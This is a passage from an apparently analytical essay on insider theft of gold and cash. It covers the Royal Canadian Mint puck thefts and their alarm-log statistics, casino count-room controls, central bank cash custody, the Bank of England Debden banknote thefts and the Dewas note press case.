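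Guards cannot hold a colleague for long just because a metal detector went off, and some harmless alarms will never be explained at the exit. A site therefore also needs steps it can take after the worker has gone home. Without touching anyone, it can record the alarm as unexplained, watch the next shift more closely, and check the gold that the worker handled on that shift, which in the refinery would have meant counting pucks.

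### The alarm log as evidence

Lawrence set off the archway detector 28 times in 41 days between December 15, 2014 and March 2, 2015, according to Canada Breaking News. Canadian Coin News' *Former Mint refinery operator stuck with five charges following ongoing theft* says the whole period lasted 41 days, but those dates span 78 days, so 41 is presumably the number of days he worked. That would mean he set off the detector on 68% of his exits if he left once each day, or 34% if he also went out at lunchtime each day.

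The Mint does not appear to have published an alarm rate for its other workers, but CFRA reported that other employees also set off the detectors. The example below uses an assumed rate, with an honest worker setting off the archway on 2% of exits, and also a much higher one.

On one day, about 1,000 honest workers would then cause 20 alarms. Lawrence, with a 68% chance of setting one off, would add 0.68 of an alarm on average. A given alarm would therefore have about a 3% chance of being his (0.68 in 20.68). A guard who expected each alarm to be harmless would have been right about 97% of the time, so it is not surprising that no single alarm worried the guards.

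The wand could still have made each alarm more informative. Suppose it finds a harmless cause, such as a buckle, for 15 of the 20 alarms set off by honest workers. Five remain unexplained, along with Lawrence's, so the chance that an unexplained alarm is his rises to 0.68 in 5.68, or about 12%. A search that found nothing should have made the guards more suspicious of him, because most honest workers' alarms would have had a visible cause.

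The evidence becomes much stronger over several weeks. At a 2% alarm rate, an honest worker would cause about 0.8 alarms in 41 exits. The chance of 28 or more is less than 1 in 10^37. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes the alarms are independent, and a worker with a metal hip would set off the archway every day without stealing anything. But such a small probability does rule out bad luck. Something metallic was going through the archway with Lawrence on most days, and the Mint needed to know what it was.

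Justice Doody noted that Lawrence set off the detector more often than any other employee without a metal implant. This comparison needs no assumed rate, and it rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, an implant. It does not rule out something like steel-toed boots that he wore home every day, but a guard with a wand should have been able to find those.

A site could use such a log without a statistician by opening an inquiry whenever someone triggers a set number of alarms within a set number of shifts. The table shows how two such rules would work, assuming 1,000 honest workers who each work 250 shifts a year and leave once per shift, and a thief who sets off the archway 68% of the time.

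| Rule for opening an inquiry | False inquiries a year if honest workers set off 2% of exits | False inquiries a year if they set off 10% | Chance of flagging the thief in one such period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 alarms in 5 shifts | about 4 | about 430 | 81% |
| 10 alarms in 20 shifts | practically none | about 1 in 11 years | 97% |

If the ordinary alarm rate is low, the quick rule is good enough, because a mint can easily handle four false inquiries a year and the thief would probably be flagged within two weeks of shifts. At a 10% rate, the same rule would produce more inquiries than the security staff could handle, but they could wait for 20 shifts and the thief would still stand out very clearly. The conclusion that Lawrence stood out therefore does not depend much on the assumed 2% rate.

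In practice, most false inquiries would involve people with a lasting harmless cause, a pattern the table leaves out. Security staff would have to deal with each cause once, by recording an implant or asking the person to wear different boots. After that, they could compare each person's readings with that person's usual level. An implant should not excuse every later alarm, because workers with implants would then pass through the archway unchecked.

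At Lawrence's pace of work, the 20 shifts after December 15 would have ended around January 22, 2015. The 10-alarm rule would probably have flagged him about two weeks before anyone outside the Mint became suspicious, and the quick rule might well have flagged him before the new year. But according to Canada Breaking News, the Mint never began an investigation of Lawrence. It had the record of his alarms, since the prosecution later used it in court. A guard on one shift could see only one alarm and one clear search, and evidently it was nobody's job to read the log across shifts.

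The log is weaker as a record of individual thefts. If he carried one puck per trip, the 22 pucks can explain at most 21 of the 28 alarms. At least one puck must have left before the first alarm in the reported period, because court documents cited by Global News date his first sale to November 27, 2014, more than two weeks earlier. The remaining alarms, at least seven, must have another cause. He may have had harmless metal on him, set off the archway twice on the same exit, or taken gold that the prosecution could not prove he stole. Justice Doody called the records "consistent with" regular smuggling and relied on them only together with other evidence.

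### A question at the bank

Lawrence's bank transactions exposed the theft. He sold the pucks to Ottawa Gold Buyers, a dealer in the Westgate shopping center, and deposited the cheques at his Royal Bank branch in the same mall. On February 6, 2015, he brought in two cheques, for C$7,992.27 and C$7,269.63, and asked to wire C$14,700 to a company in Jamaica. When a bank employee asked what the money was for, he said he had sold "gold nuggets" to the dealer. She then saw on his bank profile that he worked at the Mint.

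The bank contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who put Lawrence under surveillance. Global News reported that officers saw him visit the dealer again on March 9. They seized one puck he had sold there and found four more in his safety deposit box. The rest were accounted for by the dealer's records, which listed 18 sales in about 15 weeks.

The bank employee knew both that a customer was regularly selling gold and that he worked where people handle gold. She had less information than the Mint, and knew nothing about archway alarms or unaccompanied work in the refinery. The Mint had both the alarm log and the work rosters but apparently never compared them.

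A site would be wrong to count on this kind of luck. Lawrence used a local dealer, his own name and a bank that knew his employer. A more careful thief would have done at least one of these things differently, and the Mint would then have had no warning from outside. The bank employee's question also came late, after Lawrence had been selling gold for ten weeks, and he sold more while the police built their case.

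### Proving a theft that the Mint had not noticed

Barnes argued that the evidence was circumstantial, and Justice Doody agreed. "Nobody testified that they saw him take the gold," Doody wrote, and there was no video of it. Barnes also argued that the pucks were unmarked, so nobody could prove they came from the Mint. After the sentencing, Barnes told reporters that the Mint "to this day, still doesn't know that they've lost anything", according to CTV Ottawa.

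The last argument is the most interesting for designers of such controls because the Mint, unlike the victim in an ordinary theft case, could not testify that anything was missing. Its books had not shown a shortage, so prosecutors had to start from the gold in Lawrence's possession and show that it could only have come from the Mint.

The Mint used a custom-made spoon to take its samples, and prosecutors showed that the seized pucks fitted it. Experts found that the pucks matched the Mint's in purity as well as size. Police had seized only five pucks, so the court had to infer from the dealer's records that the other 17 Lawrence had sold were of the same kind.

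Lawrence's finances supported the case against him. He earned about C$55,000 a year, but had sent almost C$35,000 to a building contractor in Jamaica, where he was arranging to build a house, and about C$34,000 to a boat supplier in Florida. The two transfers exceeded a year's pay before tax, and he had no plausible explanation for them. Police also found latex gloves and petroleum jelly in his locker. Justice Doody said only that Lawrence could have used them to hide the gold. That caution was fair, since people keep both items for ordinary reasons.

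Justice Doody found that "the totality of the evidence" left only the conclusion that Lawrence was guilty. Each piece of evidence has a possible innocent explanation. Another refinery might make pucks of a similar size, and a worker might have savings that nobody knew about. But all of these explanations would have had to be true of a man who sold refined gold, worked alone with refined gold, and set off the metal detector more often than nearly all of his colleagues. Similarly, a series of alarms in the log is strong evidence even though each alarm is weak evidence alone.

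Barnes's attack on the Mint's security also worked against his client, because the poor security that explained why the Mint could not show a loss also explained how someone could have taken the gold unseen. Time reported the judge's finding that Lawrence "clearly had the opportunity" during the hours he worked alone.

An earlier episode helps explain how the Mint failed to notice a shortage. In 2008 its accounts showed much more gold than its staff could find. Consultants and the RCMP investigated and found no crime. The Royal Canadian Mint's *Theft ruled out; Mint's 2008 profit soars* reports that one cause was the Mint's underestimate, by 5,400 ounces, of the gold in its slag, the waste from refining. That error was about 35 times as large as Lawrence's whole theft of 22 pucks, which weighed at most about 156 ounces.

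The Mint may have improved its methods between 2008 and 2014, so this does not prove that it would have missed a shortage of 156 ounces. But it does show how uncertain a refinery's books can be. Lawrence also took the gold one puck at a time over several months, the pattern the IAEA warns of in nuclear accounting.

### Sentence and appeal

On February 2, 2017, Justice Doody sentenced Lawrence to 30 months in prison. The prosecution had asked for three years and the defense for 18 months. According to Canadian Coin News' *Former Mint refinery operator sentenced to 30 months in prison*, the judge called the crime "a blue-collar theft, not a white-collar theft", because Lawrence had breached a position of trust but was not a senior manager. The judge also observed that the Mint's security had gaps and that Lawrence had used them on 22 occasions.

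Justice Doody ordered Lawrence to pay the Mint C$190,000 in restitution, roughly the pucks' market value by then, since the price of gold had risen. He also fined Lawrence the same amount instead of ordering him to forfeit the proceeds. If Lawrence did not pay the fine within three years of his release, he would serve another two and a half years in prison.

Lawrence appealed, then dropped his challenge to the conviction and disputed only the restitution order and the fine. In *R. v. Lawrence* (2018), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the restitution order, reasoning that restitution is meant to make the victim whole. It rejected an argument that the Mint could replace the gold for less because it buys in bulk at a discount, since the Mint had lost gold it had already refined to more than 99% purity. But the court cut the fine to C$130,206.19, the amount Lawrence had received, because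 it saw this kind of fine as a way to take away what the offender gained.

That figure also suggests how easily he could sell the gold. If the 22 pucks were about the same size, the 18 he sold were worth about C$135,000, so he received roughly 96% of their value. Thieves often get much less for stolen goods, but an unmarked piece of nearly pure gold is worth the value of its metal to any dealer. Lawrence was earning about eight times his weekly salary from it. By the time of the appeal, in the summer of 2018, he had paid no restitution. He told the court that he had not sold his house because he was waiting for its value to rise.

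### Changes at the Mint and a second loss

The Mint announced security changes before the verdict. *Coin company employee accused of smuggling gold in his anus* (Ibarrola, 2016) lists high-definition cameras in all areas, a better ability to track and reconcile precious metal, and "trend analysis technology". The cameras address the refinery's reliance on a single camera, and the better tracking addresses the Mint's failure to notice the pucks were missing. The Mint did not explain what trends it would analyze. If they include archway alarms by worker, the technology may be the most valuable item on the list, because it could identify the next person with a record like Lawrence's.

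The list does not mention a better secondary search. The Mint may have changed the search without saying so, because an employer has good reason not to publish what its guards can find. If the search has not changed, someone carrying gold could still set off the archway, pass the wand check and leave, and the Mint would have to rely on the cameras, the count or the trend analysis to detect the theft.

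Gold went missing from the same site again in 2018. CTV News' *Mint employee fired after $110,000 worth of gold goes missing* (2018) reports that the Mint could not find two one-kilogram gold discs during an internal inventory in March. The Mint fired an employee and called in the RCMP. It said the gold was still missing but did not say why it had fired the employee. Global News reported that the dismissal followed an internal investigation and an administrative review. The public reports therefore do not establish who took the discs or whether the discs left through the exit.

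This time the Mint found the loss itself, although the discs weighed less than half as much as Lawrence's pucks. The new tracking system may be the reason, as the Mint's spokesperson suggested when she praised the Mint's "robust internal inventory processes". But one-kilogram discs are also much easier to track than samples from a pot of molten metal, because someone can count the discs.

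## Pocketless clothing and hand rules in cash-counting rooms

An archway metal detector does not detect paper, so a casino cannot use one to catch a worker leaving with stolen banknotes. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Count rooms; physical characteristics; count protocols* requires security staff to use a metal detector on everyone who leaves a coin-counting room, but it has no such requirement for the room where staff count notes. There, the state regulates clothing, hands and furniture to make it harder for a worker to hide a note.

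Casino count rooms are the best-documented example of this approach. States tax what casinos win, so their regulators publish detailed counting procedures. The money arrives in locked boxes. Each slot machine has one for the notes players insert, and each gaming table has one, called a drop box, for the cash players exchange for chips.

### Clothing, hands and witnesses

Everyone in a New Jersey count room, apart from state agents, must wear a full-length, one-piece outer garment without pockets and with openings only for the arms, feet and neck. They may not wear long sleeves underneath. Iowa's version also requires the garment to cover the tops of the wearer's footwear (Iowa Legislature, *Opening, counting, and recording contents of containers in the count room*, 2025). A one-piece garment has no waistband, so a thief has to reach for one of the few openings, which colleagues can watch.

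Pennsylvania has a similar rule in the Pennsylvania Code's *Counting and recording of slot cash storage boxes*. Casinos must also inspect the jumpsuits for hidden items and alterations, and staff may not take the jumpsuits out of the building, which makes it harder to add a pocket at home. But the state exempts the casino's own security and internal audit staff from wearing them, which seems too lenient given that security employees at De Beers have colluded with plant workers.

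The most unusual rule concerns workers' hands. Before taking their hands away from the count table or putting them back, workers must hold them straight out and show the backs and palms to colleagues and a camera. Taking a hand off the table without this gesture is a breach even if nobody saw a note in it, so an observer has something more definite to look for than in a diamond plant. Showing their hands before putting them back presumably also makes it harder for workers to bring something to the table, such as a counterfeit to swap for a real note.

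Other rules make it harder to hide things. In both states, any bag staff carry must be transparent, and they work at tables made of clear glass or a similar material so that anything underneath is visible on camera.

In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, at least three people must do the count, and it stops if fewer than three remain. With three people, there is still a witness if two agree to steal. The federal standards for tribal casinos, as the National Indian Gaming Commission summarizes them, allow two people at smaller operations and require three at the largest. They also require the casino to rotate the team routinely and to choose people independent of the department whose money they count.

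### One count, from locked boxes to signed total

Money can be stolen before it reaches the room, while staff collect the boxes. The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires at least three employees to remove coin buckets from slot machines and transport them. One must come from outside the slot department, and a second employee must watch whoever opens the cabinets. Maryland already required staff who collect cash boxes to wear the pocketless jumpsuit, and the Maryland State Lottery and Gaming Control Agency's *Collection of Cash Storage and Table Game Drop Boxes* (2025) proposed adding that requirement to the regulations. In New Jersey, a supervisor compares the number of boxes in the trolley with the number on the collection form, which should reveal a missing box before the count begins.

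Having different people collect and count the cash would make each job a better check on the other, but Pennsylvania does not require this of casinos. When the state defined the collection team and the counting team in its rules, the Pennsylvania Bulletin explained that a casino did not need a separate team for each job.

The Pennsylvania Code requires two locks on the count-room door, and the finance department controls the key to one of them. In New Jersey, the supervisor tethers the key that opens the drop boxes to the count table until the count is over. These rules stop someone from opening a box alone before or after the count. If there were a shortage, the sign-out record for the keys would show who could have caused it.

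A team member then tells the surveillance department that the count is about to start, and recording begins. For ordinary table games in Pennsylvania, a state employee called a casino compliance representative must also be in the room. If the representative has to leave, the count stops and everyone else leaves too. Staff test the counting machines beforehand, and the Ohio Administrative Code requires two team members to witness and sign for the test. A machine that undercounts would let someone remove the difference without a shortage appearing in the records.

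The team opens each box, empties it onto the counting table and holds the inside up to a camera. This prevents a worker from leaving a few notes in the box and coming back for them. Iowa also has the team tell surveillance which gaming table or machine each box came from when it goes on the counting table, which ties the amount to one source. If the count for that box later looks low, the casino knows which stretch of video to watch.

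One person counts the notes of each denomination in view of the camera, and a second person counts them again without knowing the first result. A counter who reports a total $100 too low and pockets the difference will be caught only if someone else has counted the full amount. The second count therefore detects a false total only if all the notes are still on the table. It also detects a theft after an accurate first count, but not a note that disappeared before the first count, because both totals would omit it. Pennsylvania allows a machine to do both counts, provided that it counts at two different stages and documents any disagreement. A machine removes most of the opportunity for a false total, but someone still has to carry the notes from the box to the machine.

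The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the minimum internal control standards* bars count-team members in tribal casinos from entering or leaving during the count except for emergencies and scheduled breaks. Pennsylvania allows the door to be opened for a few more reasons, including to let a cashier in and to take empty boxes out. Whenever someone enters or leaves, the others must show their hands and step back from the money, which guards against theft while everyone is looking at the door. Before a break, the team must count all the opened cash at least once and secure it, so any cash taken during the break would show up as a difference between that count and the next.

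Restrooms are harder to regulate. Some count rooms have their own, and Pennsylvania requires each casino to write its own procedure for using them, subject to the regulator's approval. As with the Mint's locker room, staff should account for the valuables before anyone goes in.

After the team counts the money, a cashier from outside the team recounts it before seeing their figures. For table games, nobody may wrap or bag the money until everyone has signed, and the team may not leave until the recount is finished, except in an emergency. If a worker took banknotes after the team's count, the cashier should find the shortage while the team is still in the room.

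Pennsylvania's recount can miss a note taken from a bundle, because the cashier may count bundled notes by the bundle. New Jersey has the cashier count the notes in five randomly chosen bundles of each denomination. If one of 200 bundles of a denomination is short, this check has a 2.5% chance of finding it, though a thief who shorted bundles every day would be more likely to be caught eventually.

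The team, its supervisor, the cashier and the state's representative all sign the report on table-game money. The supervisor takes the original directly to the auditors, and the supporting papers go to accounting without passing through the cashiers, so a cashier who later takes money cannot alter the figures to match. A worker and the representative then search the room for anything left behind, in case someone planned to collect it later. If the cash was short or over at any point, a supervisor must file a written explanation within 24 hours.

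### Thefts in front of the cameras

Even under rules like these, count-room staff have stolen for months. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho's *Worley Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing $64,321 from the Coeur d'Alene Casino* (2017) describes an employee who took cash while processing it in the counting room between August 7 and November 18, 2016, an average of about $620 a day. Cameras recorded many of the thefts but evidently did not stop them. Prosecutors did not explain how the casino discovered the thefts or why that took more than three months.

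A case at the Hard Rock casino in Las Vegas is less certain, because the public account comes from a civil complaint. Courthouse News reports that the casino and its insurer accused two members of the count team of putting cash into their coveralls. One of them pleaded guilty to attempted theft, according to the complaint. The plaintiffs said the cameras showed the men taking about $28,000, but the insurer had paid out $831,519. The plaintiffs did not explain the difference in their complaint. If the men took the whole amount, the video showed about 3% of it, and the rest must have been taken on days when nobody saw the thefts or for which the casino no longer had recordings. The insurer's payment might also have covered other losses.

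The count rules in Pennsylvania and New Jersey require a recording of the whole process but do not require anyone to watch all of it live. A casino could review a random sample of recordings, and the formula for exit searches would apply. Suppose staff review one shift in five and notice a theft half the time. The detection probability for one shift is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so a thief who steals every shift has less than an even chance of going undetected for seven shifts and about a 0.2% chance for 60. A review the next day recovers less money than a search at the door, but the thief cannot know in advance which shifts will be reviewed, because staff can choose them afterward.

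### Cash centers and central banks

Much less is public about clothing and searches at central banks, note printers and cash-transport companies. The Federal Reserve does not appear to publish rules on uniforms, lockers or body searches for its cash staff, but it does publish rules for the banks that deal with it. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Currency Depositing and Ordering* requires banks to deposit notes in clear plastic bags, or in clear plastic or metal containers, marked with their name or logo. If the Federal Reserve finds a counterfeit in a deposit, it charges the depositor, which gives the depositor a reason to check its own staff's work.

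Some commercial banks also store currency for the Federal Reserve in their own vaults. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Custodial Inventory Program Manual of Procedures* (2015) includes a vault log with the time of each entry and exit, the amount of money involved, and the signatures of both team members and anyone else present. The Federal Reserve Banks receive a daily report of what each vault holds, monitor deposits and withdrawals, and may send auditors without notice. Staff who stole cash from the vault would therefore have to falsify the daily reports too, and an unannounced audit could still expose the theft.

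There is less public evidence about the Federal Reserve's own counting staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's job advertisement *Cash Specialist I* calls for people who can work in a "custody team" and follow the bank's Custody Control Principles and Standards. That suggests dual control, but an advertisement is weak evidence of what happens on a shift.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the High Level Group on Systems and Procedures* (2009) is more useful because it followed a failure. In July 2008, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested a man with counterfeit notes, and he implicated a cashier at a bank branch in Dumariaganj. The branch ran a currency chest, where a commercial bank stores notes on the central bank's behalf. Inspectors found about 7 million rupees missing and more than 75,000 counterfeit notes with a face value of 40.2 million rupees. Police arrested the cashier and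 were still investigating when the report came out.

If someone had put the counterfeits there in place of real notes, which the report does not establish, the true loss would have been about 47 million rupees, and counting the notes would have revealed only 15% of it. An independent count therefore has to check that the notes are genuine. The group recommended that every bank branch have sorting machines that detect counterfeits.

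The group blamed the fraud on staff who ignored existing rules and on failed internal controls. Its recommendations included cameras, biometric access, quarterly security audits and rotating staff at currency chests so that they do not get used to breaking the rules together. As in the casino cases, the written procedure was less of a problem than the failure to check that staff followed it.

### The figure that the count team cannot change

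Every count inside the room starts after someone has opened the box, so none of the counts can show how much the box held when it arrived. To know that, the casino needs a figure that the count team did not produce.

Each slot machine has a meter that records the money going into its box, and Iowa requires accounting employees to compare each machine's meter reading with the amount the counting team recorded. If a worker takes $500 before the first count, the count will be $500 below the meter reading, even if nobody saw the theft. Staff must explain "all significant differences", but the rule does not define "significant". As at a mint, a theft smaller than the usual error might go unnoticed.

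An ordinary gaming table has no such meter. Suppose a blackjack table starts the day with $20,000 in chips and ends with $14,000, and staff add or remove none in between. If its cash box holds $10,000, the table won $4,000, the cash minus the $6,000 in chips that left the table. If a counter takes $500 before the first count, the table seems to have won $3,500. The books still balance, because the result is the same as if players had won $500 more.

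The casino could look for tables that win less than they should, but luck hides a great deal. Let m be the amount stolen each day and σ the standard deviation of the daily win, a measure of how much it varies by chance. The average shortfall becomes twice as large as its own random error after about

n = (2σ / m)²

days. With a theft of $500 a day and a standard deviation of $3,000, that is 144 days, even if the casino knows exactly what the table should win on average. If the thief spreads the thefts across 50 such tables and the casino looks only at the total, the standard deviation is about $21,200 and the same test takes 7,200 days, or nearly 20 years. The hand rules and the cameras therefore matter most for table money, where a theft before the first count leaves almost no trace in the accounts.

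A meter on the table's drop box would provide a figure to check the count against. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Proposed Revisions to 542.21 Drop and Count* (2010) covered drop boxes that automatically record the cash inserted, which were then becoming more common. Anyone who took the readings by hand would have to be independent of the count team, since a counter who stole cash could otherwise misreport the reading to match the count.

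The approach works best when the casino has independent figures from before and after the count, such as a meter reading and a cashier's blind recount. To steal unnoticed, a worker would then have to defeat both the cameras in the room and the people who produce those figures. Worn banknotes awaiting destruction are more exposed to theft because nobody can recount them once they are shredded.

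## Banknotes stolen from a destruction plant and an inspection room

Between about 1988 and 1992, Bank of England employees stole worn banknotes from the Bank's destruction plant at Debden, on the edge of Loughton in Essex. The Bank did not notice that money was missing because it had already counted the notes for the last time, so its accounts were the same whether a note was destroyed or stolen.

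The best source is Rudd (1994), the High Court judgment in the Bank's civil case against three former employees and their spouses. Judge Norman Rudd decided the case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, but looked for stronger evidence than usual because the allegation was serious.

### Two locks and one key

At Debden, staff and machines removed forgeries and foreign notes and set aside notes fit to reissue. The rest went for destruction. The sorting machines were on the top floor and the vault was in the basement, with a hoist between them.

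The Bank kept the notes in cages under dual control. Each cage had two locks, one marked with black tape and one with white, and different supervisors held the two keys. An inventory on the outside listed the contents, which staff could check by eye. The Bank also had auditors, cameras in some areas, one-way glass overlooking the top floor, and random searches. It varied the shifts so the same people would not always work together, but Rudd heard that staff could regularly override this by agreeing among themselves.

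The group got around dual control by swapping locks. New, an employee, admitted taking payment to change the locks so that a cage seemed to have one of each kind, but a single key opened both. Christine Gibson, the group leader on the late shift, held that key. Rudd found that she and a colleague, Michael Nairn, stole systematically from the Bank. Mackinnon (1994) reports in *Banknote thieves told to repay pounds 1/2 m* that a third employee, Kevin Winwright, distracted the guards.

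An auditor could have exposed the swap in seconds by trying one key in both locks. The tape showed which key each lock was supposed to need, but apparently nobody checked that the locks matched the tape.

Joining the group seems to have been easy. Winwright said in evidence that he told Nairn on a night shift, "I wouldn't mind some of this", and that Nairn invited him in (Cusick, 1994, *Bank had deal with employee over thefts*). Winwright said he acted as look-out six or seven times, for between £6,000 and £12,000 each time. He also admitted two opportunistic thefts with a colleague, Kenneth Longman, which brought them £150,000 each, and a £20,000 theft on his own. A second group leader admitted taking £500 once. Including New, six employees either confessed to some part in the thefts or lost in court.

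Staff left the building along a passage they called the Burma Road, with random searches at the end. The Bank alleged that the group avoided the times when searches took place. If so, the searches were predictable enough to be nearly useless. Unpredictable searches would have helped but might not have been enough, because with an 18% chance of detection per trip, as in the first example of an exit check, a thief would still have had about a 25% chance of making seven trips undetected.

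The popular account of how the notes got past the exit is uncertain. The Independent's *Banknotes 'stuffed in woman's underwear'* (1994) reports that the Bank's lawyer claimed in his opening speech that Gibson left each night with notes in her underwear. The Herald reports that he also claimed she moved the money to her locker first. Rudd wrote that it was "not clear" from the Bank's allegations how the money left the building, and he found only that it had been possible to get it out.

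The underwear made the case famous anyway. *BOE Closes Book on Theft-by-Underwear Saga That Inspired Films* (Meakin, 2018) lists a British television film, *Hot Money* (2001), and an American remake, *Mad Money* (2008), which moves the story to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Both films are fiction, so they are not evidence of what happened at Debden.

### The gap between last count and destruction

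The Bank said the thefts took place in the vault, after the cages had "passed through the last of the accounting processes". From there the notes went into machinery that turned them into small blocks for landfill. Rudd thought maceration, which pulps the notes, had replaced burning by then, while newspapers described an incinerator. Nobody could have counted the notes after either process.

Reconciliation needs two figures. Let C be the value of the notes at the last count and D the value that the plant actually destroys. The loss is then

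L = C − D

The Bank measured C and assumed D was the same, so its books would have shown no loss however much anyone took. This is worse than at a mint, where the books should at least show a large theft.

Weighing the waste would not have helped much. A banknote weighs roughly a gram, so if the £250,000 that Rudd attributed to the Gibsons was all in £20 notes, it weighed about 12.5 kilograms, spread over four years of a national plant's output. Moisture in the paper could easily change the weight of the waste by more than that.

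Recording serial numbers would have been more useful. Even if every note was a £50, the Gibsons' £250,000 was 5,000 notes. If the Bank had recorded the serial number of one note in a hundred before sending them to the vault, about 50 of those 5,000 would have been on its list. People spend stolen notes, and worn notes come back to the central bank. The first listed note to return would have proved that at least one note had escaped destruction, though not who had taken it. Checking serial numbers by hand would have been slow in 1990, and the check only works if someone also reads the numbers on returning notes.

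Without such a record, security depends entirely on custody. Earlier in the process, a later count can catch a theft that a camera operator misses. There is no such backup after the last count, so notes past that point need closer guarding than notes on the sorting floor, although the people handling them may think of them as rubbish. Debden seems to have done the opposite. Its one-way glass overlooked the top floor, where staff were still processing the notes, while the thefts alleged by the Bank took place in the basement. Rudd does not say whether the vault had cameras.

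The length of the gap also matters, because the value of the notes in it at any moment is their arrival rate multiplied by their waiting time. A plant that sends £10 million of notes a day for destruction and holds them for three days always has £30 million that nobody will count again. If it works an eight-hour day and destroys each note within ten minutes, the figure falls to about £210,000. A data center that stores used drives until someone shreds them has a similar gap.

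### A bag of cash at an insurance office

As at the Royal Canadian Mint, someone outside discovered the theft. In January 1992 Gibson's husband, Peter, arranged to buy a £100,000 investment bond from the insurer Reliance Mutual and brought the cash to its office in a plastic bag. When the company banked the money, a report went to a drugs intelligence unit, presumably because someone first suspected drug dealing. The unit passed the report to detectives, who eventually arrested the employees. Nairn had also bought a £30,000 bond with cash.

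The Independent's *Bank employee stole pounds 170,000* dates Winwright's thefts from September 1990 to May 1992, so they may have continued for months after that first report. An employer can't tell that thefts are continuing if its books don't show the losses.

The Bank then had to prove thefts that it had not noticed. Lawrence's lawyer in Ottawa had attacked the Mint's poor security, but the Debden defendants argued that their plant's tight security made theft inherently unlikely. This argument did not help them much, because Winwright and the second group leader had admitted stealing from the plant. The defendants also argued that the Bank had to prove particular thefts on particular dates. Rudd rejected that too, since only the thieves could know those details.

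Prosecutors in Ottawa could match the stolen gold to a spoon, but used banknotes look much the same wherever they have been, so the Bank relied on evidence from accomplices and on the families' finances. It added up what each couple spent and saved between April 1988 and March 1992, then subtracted the income it could trace.

| Couple | Income the Bank could trace | Income the couple claimed | Unexplained spending, on the Bank's figures | Judgment |
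|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | £69,000 | £308,000 | £261,000 | £250,000 |
| Longman | £43,000 | £98,000 | £106,000 | £150,000 |
| Nairn | £52,000 | £122,000 | £114,000 | £110,000 |

The couples said the difference came from cash jobs, gifts, gambling winnings and money found in dead relatives' homes, but they had records for almost none of it. Judge Rudd accepted that some of them had earned some money off the books but found their explanations "wholly incredible" for sums this large.

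He also considered whether Winwright had made up the accusations to get better treatment. Winwright had named three colleagues, and all three had large sums they could not document. If one employee in twenty had been in that position, a random choice of three would have produced this result about once in 8,000 tries. But a false accuser need not choose at random and could name the colleagues with the most expensive cars. New's evidence supports the accusations, because she named the same three people as having her change the locks, although she had also made a deal with the Bank and kept her pension.

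The Longmans' case gives a rough test of the financial method. According to Winwright's evidence, which Rudd accepted, their share was £150,000. The Bank's analysis had found only £106,000, about 70% of that. The method misses cash that people spend without a receipt. One couple is a small sample, but the gap suggests that the other two sums may also be too low, and Rudd described both as minimums.

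The Independent reported that the Bank estimated its losses at £680,000. That is exactly the sum of the three judgments and the £170,000 that Winwright admitted, so it is probably the amount the Bank could prove rather than the amount it lost. It excludes Winwright's payments for acting as look-out, which by his own account came to between £36,000 and £84,000.

Only Winwright went to prison, serving nine months of an 18-month sentence. Mackinnon reports that witnesses against the others would not talk to the police, and that prosecutors could not bring a case based only on extravagant living. The three couples had to repay £510,000 and share legal costs of perhaps £250,000.

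Recovering the money took much longer than stealing it. The Bank of England's *Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2018) records that the Bank had recovered "substantially all" of the funds after a property sale, and that the directors agreed to close the matter. The E-Sylum, a coin collectors' newsletter, quotes a Telegraph report with figures from a freedom of information request. Some 26 years after the arrests, the Bank had received £618,670 of the £697,000 that four couples owed, or about 89%. Because the total covers four couples, it presumably includes Winwright's separate settlement as well as the three judgments.

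### Rejected notes at Dewas

Printing works also have written-off notes, which inspectors reject before they circulate. In January 2018, guards at the Bank Note Press in Dewas, in central India, caught a deputy control officer from the note verification section allegedly taking such notes out. In *RBI clarifies that official apprehended by CISF not an RBI employee* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, corrected some newspapers that had called him one of its officials. The press belongs to a separate company, the Security Printing & Minting Corporation of India.

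Business Today (2018) reports that the notes were probably rejects with minor defects, which the press was supposed to dispose of on site. The defects were so slight that anyone could have spent the notes at full face value, like the worn notes at Debden. However, a police officer told News Nation (*CISF nabs note press officer for stealing currency*) that the official had taken both newly printed and rejected notes.

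The guards belonged to the Central Industrial Security Force, a paramilitary force that protects government sites. domain-b's *Bank Note Press official nabbed with Rs90 lakh stolen notes* (2018) says they saw the official go repeatedly to an empty wooden box in the corridor and stoop under a table. They watched him on camera from Thursday and caught him the next day. Business Standard's *MP note printing press official held for stealing* (2018) reports that a search found two bundles of 200-rupee notes on him.

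Business Today puts that last sum at 40,000 rupees, while PrintWeek's *Print News from Round the World* puts it at nearly 20,000. The higher figure is more likely, because two bundles of the usual 100 notes would come to 40,000. According to The Free Press Journal, searches then found about 2.6 million rupees in his office and 6.4 million at his home, or roughly 9 million rupees (about $140,000) in all.

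A court remanded him to police custody until January 22, 2018. There appears to be no public report of a trial or verdict, so the theft remains an allegation.

He helped decide which notes were defective, so he could have rejected good ones to steal later, a risk that Debden did not have. Nobody has reported that he did this, but a press can rule it out by having one team reject notes and another hold and destroy them. If the reports are right, the 2.6 million rupees in his office had not reached the exit, but a surprise inspection of offices near the verification section would have found the money.

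A supervisor was involved at both sites. Gibson led a shift and held a key, and the official at Dewas had a senior post in the section that checked the notes. But Gibson needed help because she had to get past two locks and a set of guards. The reports from Dewas mention nobody else, and the official may not have needed help if his job already gave him access to the notes. A lone thief also has no partner who might confess, and the Bank learned how the Debden thefts worked only because Winwright did.

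Peter Gibson's case came to light because he spent stolen money where a stranger had reason to report it. Most of the Dewas money was still at the official's home, so no bank clerk or insurance agent had seen it, and waiting for him to spend it could have taken years. Guards instead noticed an odd movement in a corridor, the kind that hand rules in casino count rooms make easier to see. It probably also helped that the guards belonged to a separate force and did not work for him.

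### Exit searches and rank

The press reports don't establish that guards at Dewas searched senior officials less carefully than other workers, but they do suggest that the exit check hardly affected him. If he carried out the 6.4 million rupees two bundles at a time, he needed 160 trips with 200-rupee notes or 64 trips with 500-rupee notes. A check with a 5% chance of catching him on each trip would have stopped him within 64 trips about 96% of the time. His actual chance of being caught on each trip was therefore probably well below 5%, unless he took much more each time or found another way out.

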